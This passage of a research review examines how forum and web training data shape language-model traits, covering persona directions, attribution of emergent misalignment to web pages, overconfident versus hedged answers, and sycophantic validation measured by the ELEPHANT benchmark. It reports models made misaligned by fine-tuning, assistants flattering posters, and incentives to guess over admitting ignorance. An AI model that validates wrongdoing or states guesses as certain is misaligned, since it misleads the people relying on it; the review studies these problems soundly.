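Influence scores also don't show why an example matters. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as subtlety and overconfidence, and found that influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong. The link was only moderate, and choosing training examples by these ratings changed the model's behavior less than choosing them by influence. Overconfident forum answers might therefore have a disproportionate effect on a model, but Paulo and colleagues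 measured harmfulness, not overclaiming.

### Trait directions

Instead of starting from one sentence, researchers can look for a pattern inside the model that goes with a trait. As a model reads or writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as activations. To find a trait direction, researchers collect answers with the trait and answers without it, average the activations of each group at one layer, and subtract:

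$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Chen, Arditi and colleagues popularized this approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to show its opposite. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only the clear examples. They compute $v$ by subtracting the average activations for the opposite from the average activations for the trait. To check the result, they add a multiple of $v$ to the model's activations while it writes. If the answers become more sycophantic, the direction has some effect on the trait.

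Real layers have thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. Suppose two sympathetic answers have average activations of (4, 3) and (6, 1), and two matter-of-fact ones have (1, −1) and (3, −3). The group averages are (5, 2) and (2, −2), so their difference is $v$ = (3, 4). Dividing $v$ by its length, 5, gives the unit direction $\hat{v}$ = (0.6, 0.8).

Researchers can score any training example by projecting its activations onto this direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A Reddit reply to a bereaved person, with activations of (6, 3), scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. A sympathetic reply to the tenant, with activations of (3, 4), scores 5.

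The bereavement reply scores higher, but it may teach the model less, because the model probably answers bereaved people with sympathy already. Chen, Arditi and colleagues allow for this with the projection difference, which subtracts the score of the model's own answer to the same prompt:

$$s = \hat{v} \cdot [a(\text{prompt, training answer}) - a(\text{prompt, model's own answer})]$$

Here $a$ stands for the average activations.

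| Prompt | Forum reply | Score | Model's own answer | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | (6, 3) | 6 | (7, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Deposit | (3, 4) | 5 | (3, −1) | 1 | 4 |

By this measure, the reply about the deposit is the one more likely to change the model.

Projection is much faster than computing influence. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, timed the methods on 1,000 training examples. Simple projection took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142, and influence functions took 1,161, not counting the time to estimate the inverse Hessian. They also showed mathematically that projection roughly approximates influence but ignores how the model's weights connect one example to another.

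The approximation works poorly when the training examples have little obvious connection to the trait. In one test, training on faulty solutions to school mathematics problems made a model's answers to unrelated questions more "evil". Simple projection sometimes failed completely to identify the faulty solutions, while gradient-based methods did better. Similarly, a dry programming answer from a forum could conceivably make a model more confident about medicine, even if that answer doesn't score high on any direction for confidence.

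### Screening real conversations

Kowal and colleagues report that Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used their directions to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model a particular trait. They then tried several attribution methods themselves on Open Assistant, a collection of chats that people wrote from scratch. About 2% to 3% of its content is toxic. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter base model on the English conversations raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100.

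The researchers next kept only the 5% of conversations with the lowest projections onto an "evil" direction. A model fine-tuned on those also reached 67 on the instruction test, while its "evil" score rose only to 0.8. Simple projection gave the best overall results in this experiment, even though it required the least computation.

This is useful evidence that the method works on human-written text, though the differences in the "evil" score were small. Researchers could use the same procedure to rank Stack Exchange or Reddit answers along a direction for hedging or sympathy, then check the ranking by fine-tuning on the top and bottom answers.

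The quality of a direction depends on the examples used to find it, and some models won't produce those examples. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes an attempt to find an "evil" direction in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The model refused to write evil answers, so there was nothing to average. The researchers instead extracted the direction from a version of the model that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral, and it worked when they added it to the original model. Requests for sympathy or hedging are unlikely to trigger refusals, but a request to invent professional credentials might.

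### When the directions form

If a trait direction appeared only during fine-tuning, that would suggest it came from the fine-tuning data. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for trait directions at 17 points in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to adopt a trait, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had the trait and let the model continue the text.

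Usable directions for traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may form even earlier, because the method can't work until the model writes coherent sentences. The direction for "evil" reached its full effect very early, while the one for humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The early directions still worked on the finished assistant after fine-tuning and preference training, even though the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final pretraining versions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The main results also held for Apertus, a model trained on different data, whose earliest available version had completed 1.4% of pretraining.

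So fine-tuning on a forum's answers may change how readily a model shows a trait it can already represent, such as sycophancy, but it probably doesn't create the trait. Forums could still be the trait's original source, since the first 13 billion tokens presumably included some forum pages. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not investigate which documents formed the directions or study hedging or overclaiming.

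Their results also show that a trait's label can obscure which kinds of answers lie behind it. They sorted the answers behind the sycophancy direction by type and found that few contained emotional validation. A low score on that direction would therefore be weak evidence that a forum has few sympathetic replies.

### Searching the web for a feature

Researchers don't have to choose a trait in advance. They can use a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognizable things, such as sarcasm or a refusal. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used such features to search for web pages linked to misbehavior in four open models.

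Researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on sound advice about the same subject. They then compared the copies to find which features had become more active in the misaligned one. They picked about 30 promising features per model and strengthened each one in the copy trained on sound advice. About a fifth of these features caused coherent misaligned answers. The strongest, which they labeled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", did so 62% of the time in Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters.

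The next step was to find text that activated these features. Vetter and colleagues took a million web pages from the data collection used for Olmo 3 and gave each page $y$ a score for feature $i$:

$$Z_i(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} a_i(y_t)$$

This is the feature's activity $a_i$ averaged over the page's tokens. The calculation needs no gradients, so it takes much less compute than an influence function. But it requires a sparse autoencoder for the model, and people have to choose features partly by reading machine-written descriptions of them, which is subjective.

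The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and political opinion posts. Features for sarcasm picked out pages on very different topics that shared a mocking tone. The method can therefore find pages by style as well as by subject, as a search for forum conventions would require.

Vetter and colleagues then tested whether the pages could cause misalignment. For three features, they selected 1,000 high-scoring pages, had a model write a prompt for each, and removed web clutter while keeping as much of the original wording as possible. In a second version, GPT-4o mini used each page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table shows results for two of the models. All runs used the same learning rate.

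| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2, misaligned (incoherent) | Gemma 3, misaligned (incoherent) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages, tidied | 2.29% (73.33%) | 4.58% (32.08%) |
| Model-written pairs from those pages | 6.25% (16.25%) | 10.42% (9.58%) |

The human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. The model-written pairs caused far less incoherence and more misalignment, though much less than the 17% to 35% caused by the original harmful advice. Pairs made from the pages that activated Gemma 3's feature also misaligned Gemma 2, which reached a misalignment rate of 10.83% when trained at a lower learning rate.

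Model-written pairs based on random web pages caused less misalignment (3.75% for Gemma 2 and 3.96% for Gemma 3). So the content of the selected pages mattered, but the models seem to have learned from it only when it was in a suitable form.

Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the benefit came from the question-and-answer format or from a language model's phrasing. If the format matters, forum answers should pass on their traits more easily than blog posts do, because each answer already replies to a question. If the phrasing matters, forum text may have its main effect after a model has rewritten it, as with Olmo 3's Reddit flashcards.

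LIMA is slight evidence for the first possibility, since it learned to answer coherently from mostly human-written text. But LIMA started from a base model, while Vetter and colleagues used finished assistants, which may be harder to retrain on text unlike their usual replies. Neither study compared forum answers with model-written versions of the same answers. The web experiment measured harmful behavior, which may spread differently from a habit such as hedging.

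### Activating a feature and causing a trait

A page can activate a feature without having caused the associated trait. For example, a Reddit thread of complaints about flattering chatbots might activate a sycophancy feature even if every reply is blunt. The model may also have learned the trait long before it was trained on that page, or from thousands of similar pages.

Text can strengthen a feature without noticeably changing the behavior that researchers associate with it. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 1,000 raw pages that most activated a feature, that feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. Yet the human-written pages they tested for misalignment produced hardly any coherent misalignment. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) scores whole training sets and a collection of Reddit replies on a sycophancy direction, and likewise cautions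 that such scores don't establish a cause.

Vetter and colleagues cite evidence that models can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. A search for text that displays a trait would miss such data.

Influence functions come closer to measuring cause because they estimate how a model would change if a document had more or less weight in training. But they estimate the effect of a small change, and removing all of Reddit would be a large one. Influence scores also don't capture how training examples interact, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, so they can miss cases where one document could substitute for another.

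To test whether a forum caused a trait, researchers would need to train several models that differ only in their forum text. For sympathetic openings, they could prepare four versions of the same training data:

- the complete data;
- the data without the forum replies that score highest on a sympathy direction;
- the data without an equal amount of randomly chosen text on the same topics;
- the data with the high-scoring replies rewritten in a neutral tone, keeping their information.

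Every model would then get identical fine-tuning and preference training and answer the same questions with web search off. Several runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance.

If the replies caused the trait, removing or rewriting them should reduce sympathetic openings more than removing random text does. If only removal has this effect, the cause is more likely to be the subjects people discuss on those boards than the way they reply.

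If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned the same opening from advice columns or chatbot transcripts. Researchers could then start with data that contains none of these sources and add them back one at a time.

Vetter and colleagues write that they lacked the compute to add or filter documents during pretraining or mid-training. Mid-training is the easier place to start because it is much shorter and so takes less compute, but the trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied had mostly formed long before that stage. A mid-training experiment could show whether forum replies make an assistant more likely to open with sympathy, but finding out whether those replies first taught the model to do so would require training from scratch, probably with much smaller models.

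## Confidence and hedging

People who don't know the answer to a forum question usually don't reply, so "I don't know" is rare in the archive even when almost no one who read the question knew the answer. A model that learns from the people who did reply may copy their confidence without having their knowledge, and so learn to overclaim even if every answer it saw was correct.

### What silent readers leave out

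Suppose 1,000 people read a question about how many days landlords in one state have to return a deposit.

| Readers | Number | Answers they post |
|---|---|---|
| Know the deadline | 100 | 20, all right |
| Wrongly think they know it | 50 | 10, all wrong |
| Know that they don't know | 850 | None |

All 30 answers state a number of days without hedging, and two-thirds of them are right. None says "I don't know", although 85% of the readers could have said so. On Stack Exchange, other users would have flagged such a reply as a non-answer. If voters then push eight of the ten wrong answers out of view, about 91% of the remaining 22 are right.

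Voting has made the flat wording more justified, because nearly all the remaining writers know the deadline. But it doesn't help when a model is later asked the same question about a state its training data barely covers. The model has learned that such questions are answered with a number of days and no hedge, and it can produce a number even if it hasn't learned the right one. It also can't skip the question, as the 850 readers did, because an assistant has to reply to every prompt.

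Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) describes the general problem of training a model to imitate people who know more than it does. Gao's argument rests on a basic rule of probability:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

A forum writer gives an answer $x$ knowing some fact $h$. A model that doesn't know $h$ imitates such writers best by picking one of its possible values at random, weighted by the model's own estimate of the odds, and then writing $x$ as if it had known that value all along.

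Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to a 30-day deadline, 30% to 21 days and 20% to 14 days. If every informed writer states the deadline flatly, the best imitation is to say "30 days" half the time, "21 days" 30% of the time and "14 days" 20% of the time, with no hedge. Training would discourage "probably 30 days", because none of the writers put it that way. Gao adds that nothing in the output marks the answer as a guess. Conversely, a model with more information than the people it imitates will seem less informed than it is.

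The selection effect also occurs outside forums. Encyclopedias leave out what their authors don't know, and a hired writer can look up an answer before writing it. *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, an online essay, argues that training an assistant to imitate an ideal expert who is never confused gives it no practice at noticing its own confusion, and that examples of a model doing so are hard to produce. If the selection effect causes overclaiming, forums are probably one contributor among several.

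### Counting hedges on Stack Exchange

A simpler version of the argument is that forum answers sound certain, so models do too. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) checked this by searching the Stack Exchange part of the Pile for five uncertainty phrases, such as "I think" and "it could be", and seven certainty phrases, such as "I'm sure" and "it must be". The table shows how often these phrases appear per million words. The rows that leave out a phrase are calculated from the published counts.

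| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, all five | 222 | 436 |
| Uncertainty, without "I think" | 60 | 134 |
| Certainty, all seven | 280 | 104 |
| Certainty, without "I know" | 34 | 35 |

Answers contain about twice as many of the uncertainty phrases as questions do, and fewer than half as many of the certainty phrases. This counts against the simple claim. A model that used these phrases in the same proportions as answerers would hedge about four times as often as it expressed certainty.

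However, the result for certainty depends on the phrase "I know", which accounts for 245 of the 280 instances in questions. Without it, the two rates are almost equal. People asking for help probably write "I know" mostly about things other than the answer, as in "I know this is a basic question, but". When the researchers read 100 uses of "I'm sure" in questions, 34 admitted ignorance or showed that the writer belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error".

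The result for hedging holds up better, because answers still contain hedges at about twice the rate that questions do when "I think" is left out. But some hedges don't express doubt. In a sample of 100 uses of "I think" in answers, 25 were polite ways to give an instruction or correction, such as "I think you meant to write".

Most answers contain none of the listed phrases. There were about 64 listed hedges per thousand answers, so at most about 6% of answers had one. Some of the others must hedge in different words, such as "probably", but many just state the solution, and readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with the beginning of an AI's reply. The participants chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time, whether the reply began plainly or with a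 certainty phrase. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

Tone and detail also convey confidence. *LACIE*, by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, lists an authoritative manner and additional knowledge of the subject among the implicit signs of confidence. A Stack Overflow answer with twelve lines of code and a link to the manual sounds confident even if it uses none of the listed phrases.

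The count can't test the selection effect either, because people who stay silent contribute no phrases to count. Stack Exchange answerers could hedge more than askers and still give a model almost no examples of "I don't know". The count also doesn't show whether the hedged answers were more often wrong.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto made the count to explain why GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered trivia questions more accurately after a hedge than after a certainty phrase. They had put phrases such as "I think it's" after the questions and let the model complete the answer. Across four sets of questions, it was right 47% of the time after a hedge and 40% after a certainty phrase. On one set, accuracy was 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% after "I'm certain it's".

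They suggest that models may be mimicking text in which people sound certain when describing problems and hedge when answering. If so, a forum convention affected how often GPT-3 was right as well as how it sounded. But phrases that presuppose a fact, such as "We realize it's", caused much of the gap, and few people would answer a trivia question that way. GPT-3 also came out before the Pile, so the counts come from text similar to its training data, not from the data itself.

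### Training on facts a model doesn't know

If models copy the confidence of informed writers, changing how the training answers treat unfamiliar questions should change how the model responds to other unfamiliar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama 2. They put trivia questions to the base model 12 times each and treated a question as more unfamiliar the more often the model got it wrong. Then they fine-tuned three versions:

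- One trained on the correct answer to every question. As test questions became less familiar, it gave more and more wrong answers.
- One trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and on correct answers for the rest. It said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar.
- One trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but placed at random. Its use of the phrase did not depend on how familiar a question was.

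Kang and colleagues explain this as a kind of blind guess. When a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training examples, it can still reduce the loss by learning what those answers tend to look like, and it later falls back on that kind of answer. In a multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were B half the time and C the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C.

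This fits the selection effect well. If a forum's answers to obscure questions are always specific and confident, a model fine-tuned on them should fall back on specific, confident answers. The third version also suggests that forums couldn't fix the problem by allowing people to post "I don't know". Those replies would show what people didn't know, which is often different from what the model doesn't know, so the phrase would appear almost at random relative to the model's own gaps.

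Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a related worry, that training a model to state facts it doesn't know damages its use of the facts it does know. They gave a base version of Google's PaLM 2 short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They counted a fact as unknown if the model got it wrong in all 170 attempts, which used ten different sets of examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

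The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best moment, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorized everything, and its answers to new questions had become less accurate. A simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

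Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and accuracy is a percentage. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half raises $u$ from 0 to 0.5 and should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

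Training a copy of the model only on unknown facts also made it worse at recalling facts the model had known well. Its accuracy on questions the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all the questions, the share it answered correctly fell from 43% to about 36%, while the share it answered wrongly fell from 57% to 22%. Further training no longer lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered.

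It is less clear that the original damage came from a learned habit of guessing. Gekhman and colleagues thought it did, partly because training on unknown facts about where places are could also harm answers about who founded a company. But *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes most of the damage to interference between similar facts. After learning that the invented city "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that a place called "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, even when the researchers taught the model many facts about places with names like this.

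If the model had been learning to answer without grounds, training on the codes should have taught it that too. Other work also suggests that new facts affect a model's answers where they don't apply. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier researchers found that newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

Models may make confident mistakes without having seen confident human examples. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models start making overconfident wrong predictions as soon as they begin to acquire knowledge. Kang and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence for copying than Gekhman and colleagues', because it changed the form of the answers and the model's default changed with it. Both experiments used trivia-style questions rather than forum threads, and neither measured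 how much of the effect comes from forums.

### Raters and graders who penalize doubt

Preference training is the rival explanation with the most direct evidence. In 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. The researchers also wrote 48 prompts to elicit these expressions, mostly by asking for them directly. With those prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% hedged, although some of the smaller models hedged more often than they expressed certainty.

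Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compared versions of the same model families at different stages of training to find out when this preference for certainty begins. OpenAI's base model and its supervised fine-tuned version produced more hedges than certainty phrases, but the version after preference training did the opposite. Llama 2's base models also produced more hedges, while its chat models as a group produced more certainty phrases.

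This timing points to preference training rather than forums as the main cause of explicit certainty phrases. The base models, which are closest to raw web text, favored hedges, as Stack Exchange answerers do. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because OpenAI's versions may differ in ways the company hasn't disclosed.

The researchers also examined a public reward model from the Open Assistant project. They paired questions about capital cities with replies that were just openings, such as "I think it's", so the scores mostly reflect wording. Plain statements averaged 4.03, certainty phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain statements and hedges means the plain reply should be preferred more than 99% of the time.

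The human preferences used to train that reward model were much milder. In its training data, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that annotators chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Certainty phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the annotators seem to have disliked hedges rather than liked certainty. They may also have rejected some hedged answers because the content was worse. Training turned a difference of about half a percentage point into a heavy penalty, and an assistant trained against such a model would learn to leave out hedges.

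Goyal and colleagues' results for Reddit's opening posts suggest that forum voters may share this bias. An easy test would be to have StackLLaMA's reward model, which was trained on Stack Exchange votes, score the same answers with and without hedges.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) blames hallucination on the way developers test models. On a typical benchmark, a correct answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. The paper argues that developers optimize models for such tests, and that the remedy is to change the scoring of the leading benchmarks instead of adding new tests for hallucination.

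Kang and colleagues showed that scoring can have this effect during training. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also cost 3 points, the model increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. When it cost nothing, the model increasingly declined to answer. Under the second rule, answering with a probability $p$ of being right pays only if

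$$2p - 3(1 - p) > 0$$

which means $p$ must be above 60%. Stack Overflow's points also make guessing cheap, but people there can stay silent at no cost.

Some false statements would occur even without these incentives. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a base model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. It also describes post-training as reducing these falsehoods but worsening calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated base model can still state a falsehood without hedging. If it gives "30 days" a probability of 50%, it will write "30 days" half the time, without showing readers the probability.

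### Comparing people with models

People seem to hedge more than assistants, though the best direct comparison comes from an unusual setting. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025), people took a quiz while chatting with a partner who tried to steer them toward a particular answer. The partner was either a model or another person, who could win a bonus for being persuasive. The main study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a follow-up used DeepSeek v3. For about half of the questions, the partner had to argue for the wrong answer.

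The human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than the models did. The models used more maximizers, which are words such as "absolutely" and "completely". Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude's use of maximizers statistically accounted for part of this gap, but hedging did not predict whether people went along.

Models told to persuade may hedge less than when answering an ordinary question. The word lists were also crude, since they counted "about", "could" and "would" as hedges wherever they appeared. The people were paid participants who wrote about 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70, so they weren't much like forum answerers. A closer comparison would measure hedging in accepted Stack Exchange answers and in an assistant's answers to the same questions.

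There is better evidence that assistants learn some hedging conventions from human text. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages. The prompts told the model to say how sure it was and gave five examples of certainty and five of uncertainty in each language. Native speakers then rated the strength of its wording.

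In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak, such as the equivalent of "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 42% in English. These differences broadly match what linguists have found among human speakers, and they persisted through all of GPT-4o's later training. A site's hedging conventions could persist too, but a language's conventions appear in far more text than Stack Exchange's do, and users choose a language every time they write a prompt.

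### Hedges that track doubt

Hedges are useful when they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. If an assistant began every answer with "I think", the phrase wouldn't help readers tell which answers to doubt. Forum text contains useful hedges, but it also contains phrases like "I think you meant to write", which are often just polite. A model that copied answerers' hedges could therefore sound modest without becoming more informative.

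To distinguish the two, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compare an answer's wording with the model's own consistency. For an answer with $n$ claims, they define

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|$$

The decisiveness $d_i$ is the probability that a reader would assign to claim $i$ based on its wording alone. The confidence $c_i$ is the share of answers that don't contradict the claim when the model answers the same question 20 more times. The numbers in the next table are invented.

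| Answer | Repeats that agree | Confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "21 days" | 12 of 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "Probably 21 days" | 12 of 20 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| "Probably Paris" | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Adding "probably" improves the score for the answer about the deadline, where the model is uncertain, but lowers it for the answer about Paris, where the model gives the same answer every time and the hedge is just a stock phrase.

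Yona and colleagues tested three of Google's Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They weighted every level of confidence equally when averaging the scores, so a model that always answers flatly gets 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and used no hedges, however inconsistent their answers were. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges still matched the consistency of the models' answers only weakly.

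Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto instead compared GPT-3's wording with its accuracy. They used 50 examples in the prompt to teach it to hedge when it was unsure. Its hedged answers were right 74% of the time and its unhedged ones 83%, so the hedges were somewhat informative. When they taught it to add certainty phrases instead, answers with those phrases were right about as often as answers without them.

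The next table shows how often strongly worded answers were wrong in two later studies, one by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues and one by Rathi and colleagues. Both used questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but with different prompts and ways of classifying the wording, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Study | Models | Strongly worded answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
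| Zhou, Hwang and colleagues | Nine models available in 2023 | 47% |
| Rathi and colleagues | GPT-4o, English | 11% |
| Rathi and colleagues | GPT-4o, average of five languages | 15% |
| Rathi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, average of five languages | 39% |
| Rathi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, average of five languages | 49% |

GPT-4o's wording gave some indication of whether an answer was right. About 19% of all its English answers were wrong, compared with 11% of the strongly worded ones. For the two Llama models, strongly worded answers were no more likely to be right than the rest.

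Misplaced confidence can also make later hedges less useful. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI partner and told them after each round whether they had chosen correctly. In one version, the partner gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and after that its wording always matched its accuracy. Players in this version chose correctly in only 86% of the rounds where the wording was accurate, compared with 98% for players whose partner had been underconfident. Players with the overconfident partner also relied on hedged answers more often than people who had received no feedback, even though all of that partner's hedged answers were wrong.

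It is unclear how well the wording of the leading models of late 2026 matches their accuracy. They are far more accurate than GPT-4o, so their unhedged statements are right more often, but this doesn't show whether they hedge the answers they get wrong. Researchers could run Yona and colleagues' test on current assistants. They could also run it on every published stage of Olmo 3 to find out when in training the model's wording stops matching its confidence.

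## Giving advice: directness, validation and disclaimers

An adviser who is sure of the answer can still hedge to avoid hurting someone. For example, someone who thinks a friend should leave a boyfriend may only say "you could try talking to him". Chat assistants usually advise this gently, but most of the forum users whose advice researchers have measured do not, which is evidence against forums being the source of the habit.

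### What ELEPHANT measures

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a benchmark that compares assistants' advice with people's. They started from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A reply can protect the asker's face by approving of them or by not correcting them. The benchmark looks for four ways of doing this:

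- Validation affirms the asker's feelings or conduct, as in "it's understandable that you feel upset".
- Indirectness avoids a clear statement of what the asker should do.
- Framing sycophancy accepts a doubtful assumption in the question. For example, somebody who was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless, and the reply offers tips.
- Moral sycophancy tells both parties to a quarrel, each asking separately, that they did nothing wrong.

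The prompts come in four sets. The largest has 3,777 statements from the subreddit r/Advice that rest on an assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Another has 3,027 open questions about relationships, identity and similar matters, each with a human reply. A third has 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the board ruled against the poster, each with its top-voted comment. The last has 1,591 pairs, each made up of a post from r/AmITheAsshole and GPT-4o's retelling of it from the other party's point of view.

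Only some of the human replies to the open questions come from forums. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), lists four studies that supplied them. One compared ChatGPT with professional advice columnists, and another, AdvisorQA, collected its advice from Reddit. The r/AmITheAsshole comments all come from Reddit, but they are probably blunter than most comments on the site because the board's rules require a verdict.

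One poster on that board asked about leaving bags of trash on a tree branch in a park without bins. The top commenter ruled against the poster and explained that visitors to such parks should take their trash home. GPT-4o replied that the poster's "intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

GPT-4o also served as the judge, and decided for each reply whether it was validating, indirect or accepting of the asker's framing. On a sample of 150 replies per trait, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. A model's score for a trait is

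$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\right]$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and $s$ is 1 if the reply has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. A model that validates in 72% of its replies, where people do so in 22% of theirs, scores 0.50.

Those happen to be the averages for the open questions. Across 11 models from 2023 to 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that

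- 72% of the models' replies were validating, compared with 22% of people's;
- 84% were indirect, compared with 21%;
- 88% accepted the asker's framing, compared with 60%.

The gaps were about as large on the r/AmITheAsshole posts, where validation is harder to defend. In 48% of the paired quarrels, the models told both sides they were not at fault. The main exception was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which validated the r/AmITheAsshole posters about as rarely as Reddit's commenters did. An assistant can evidently be as sparing with sympathy as people are, even though Gemini's training data, like the other models', presumably included forums.

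Some of the gap may come from length, which the score doesn't adjust for. The judge gives a single yes or no for the whole reply, and a long reply has more room for one sympathetic sentence than a two-line comment.

Validation can also affect what people do afterwards. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. Even one conversation with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to take responsibility.

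### When assistants begin to validate

Yang and colleagues ran ELEPHANT on the published training stages of three open models: Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (which the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1) and SmolLM3 (a small model from Hugging Face). They gave the base models each question in a plain question-and-answer layout without chat formatting, so the base models' replies are one of the best available estimates of how advice would read if a model simply continued web text.

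The table gives the percentage of replies with each trait. Where there is a range, it covers the three models.

| Replies | Open questions: validating | Open questions: indirect | r/AmITheAsshole: validating | r/AmITheAsshole: indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 | 19 | 7 | 4 |
| Base models, all replies | 22–30 | 20–35 | 5–10 | 4–8 |
| Base models, coherent replies only | 37–47 | 37–59 | 14–20 | 7–12 |
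| After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 65–84 | 87–90 | 56–74 | 66–73 |
| After preference training | 61–90 | 87–94 | 51–88 | 69–84 |

The base models' coherent replies were validating about twice as often as people's. These replies are a fairer comparison than the full set in the first two rows, where base models advise almost exactly as people do. Only 31% to 48% of the base models' replies to the open questions passed a check for coherence and relevance, and a reply that trails off into repetition is unlikely to be sympathetic.

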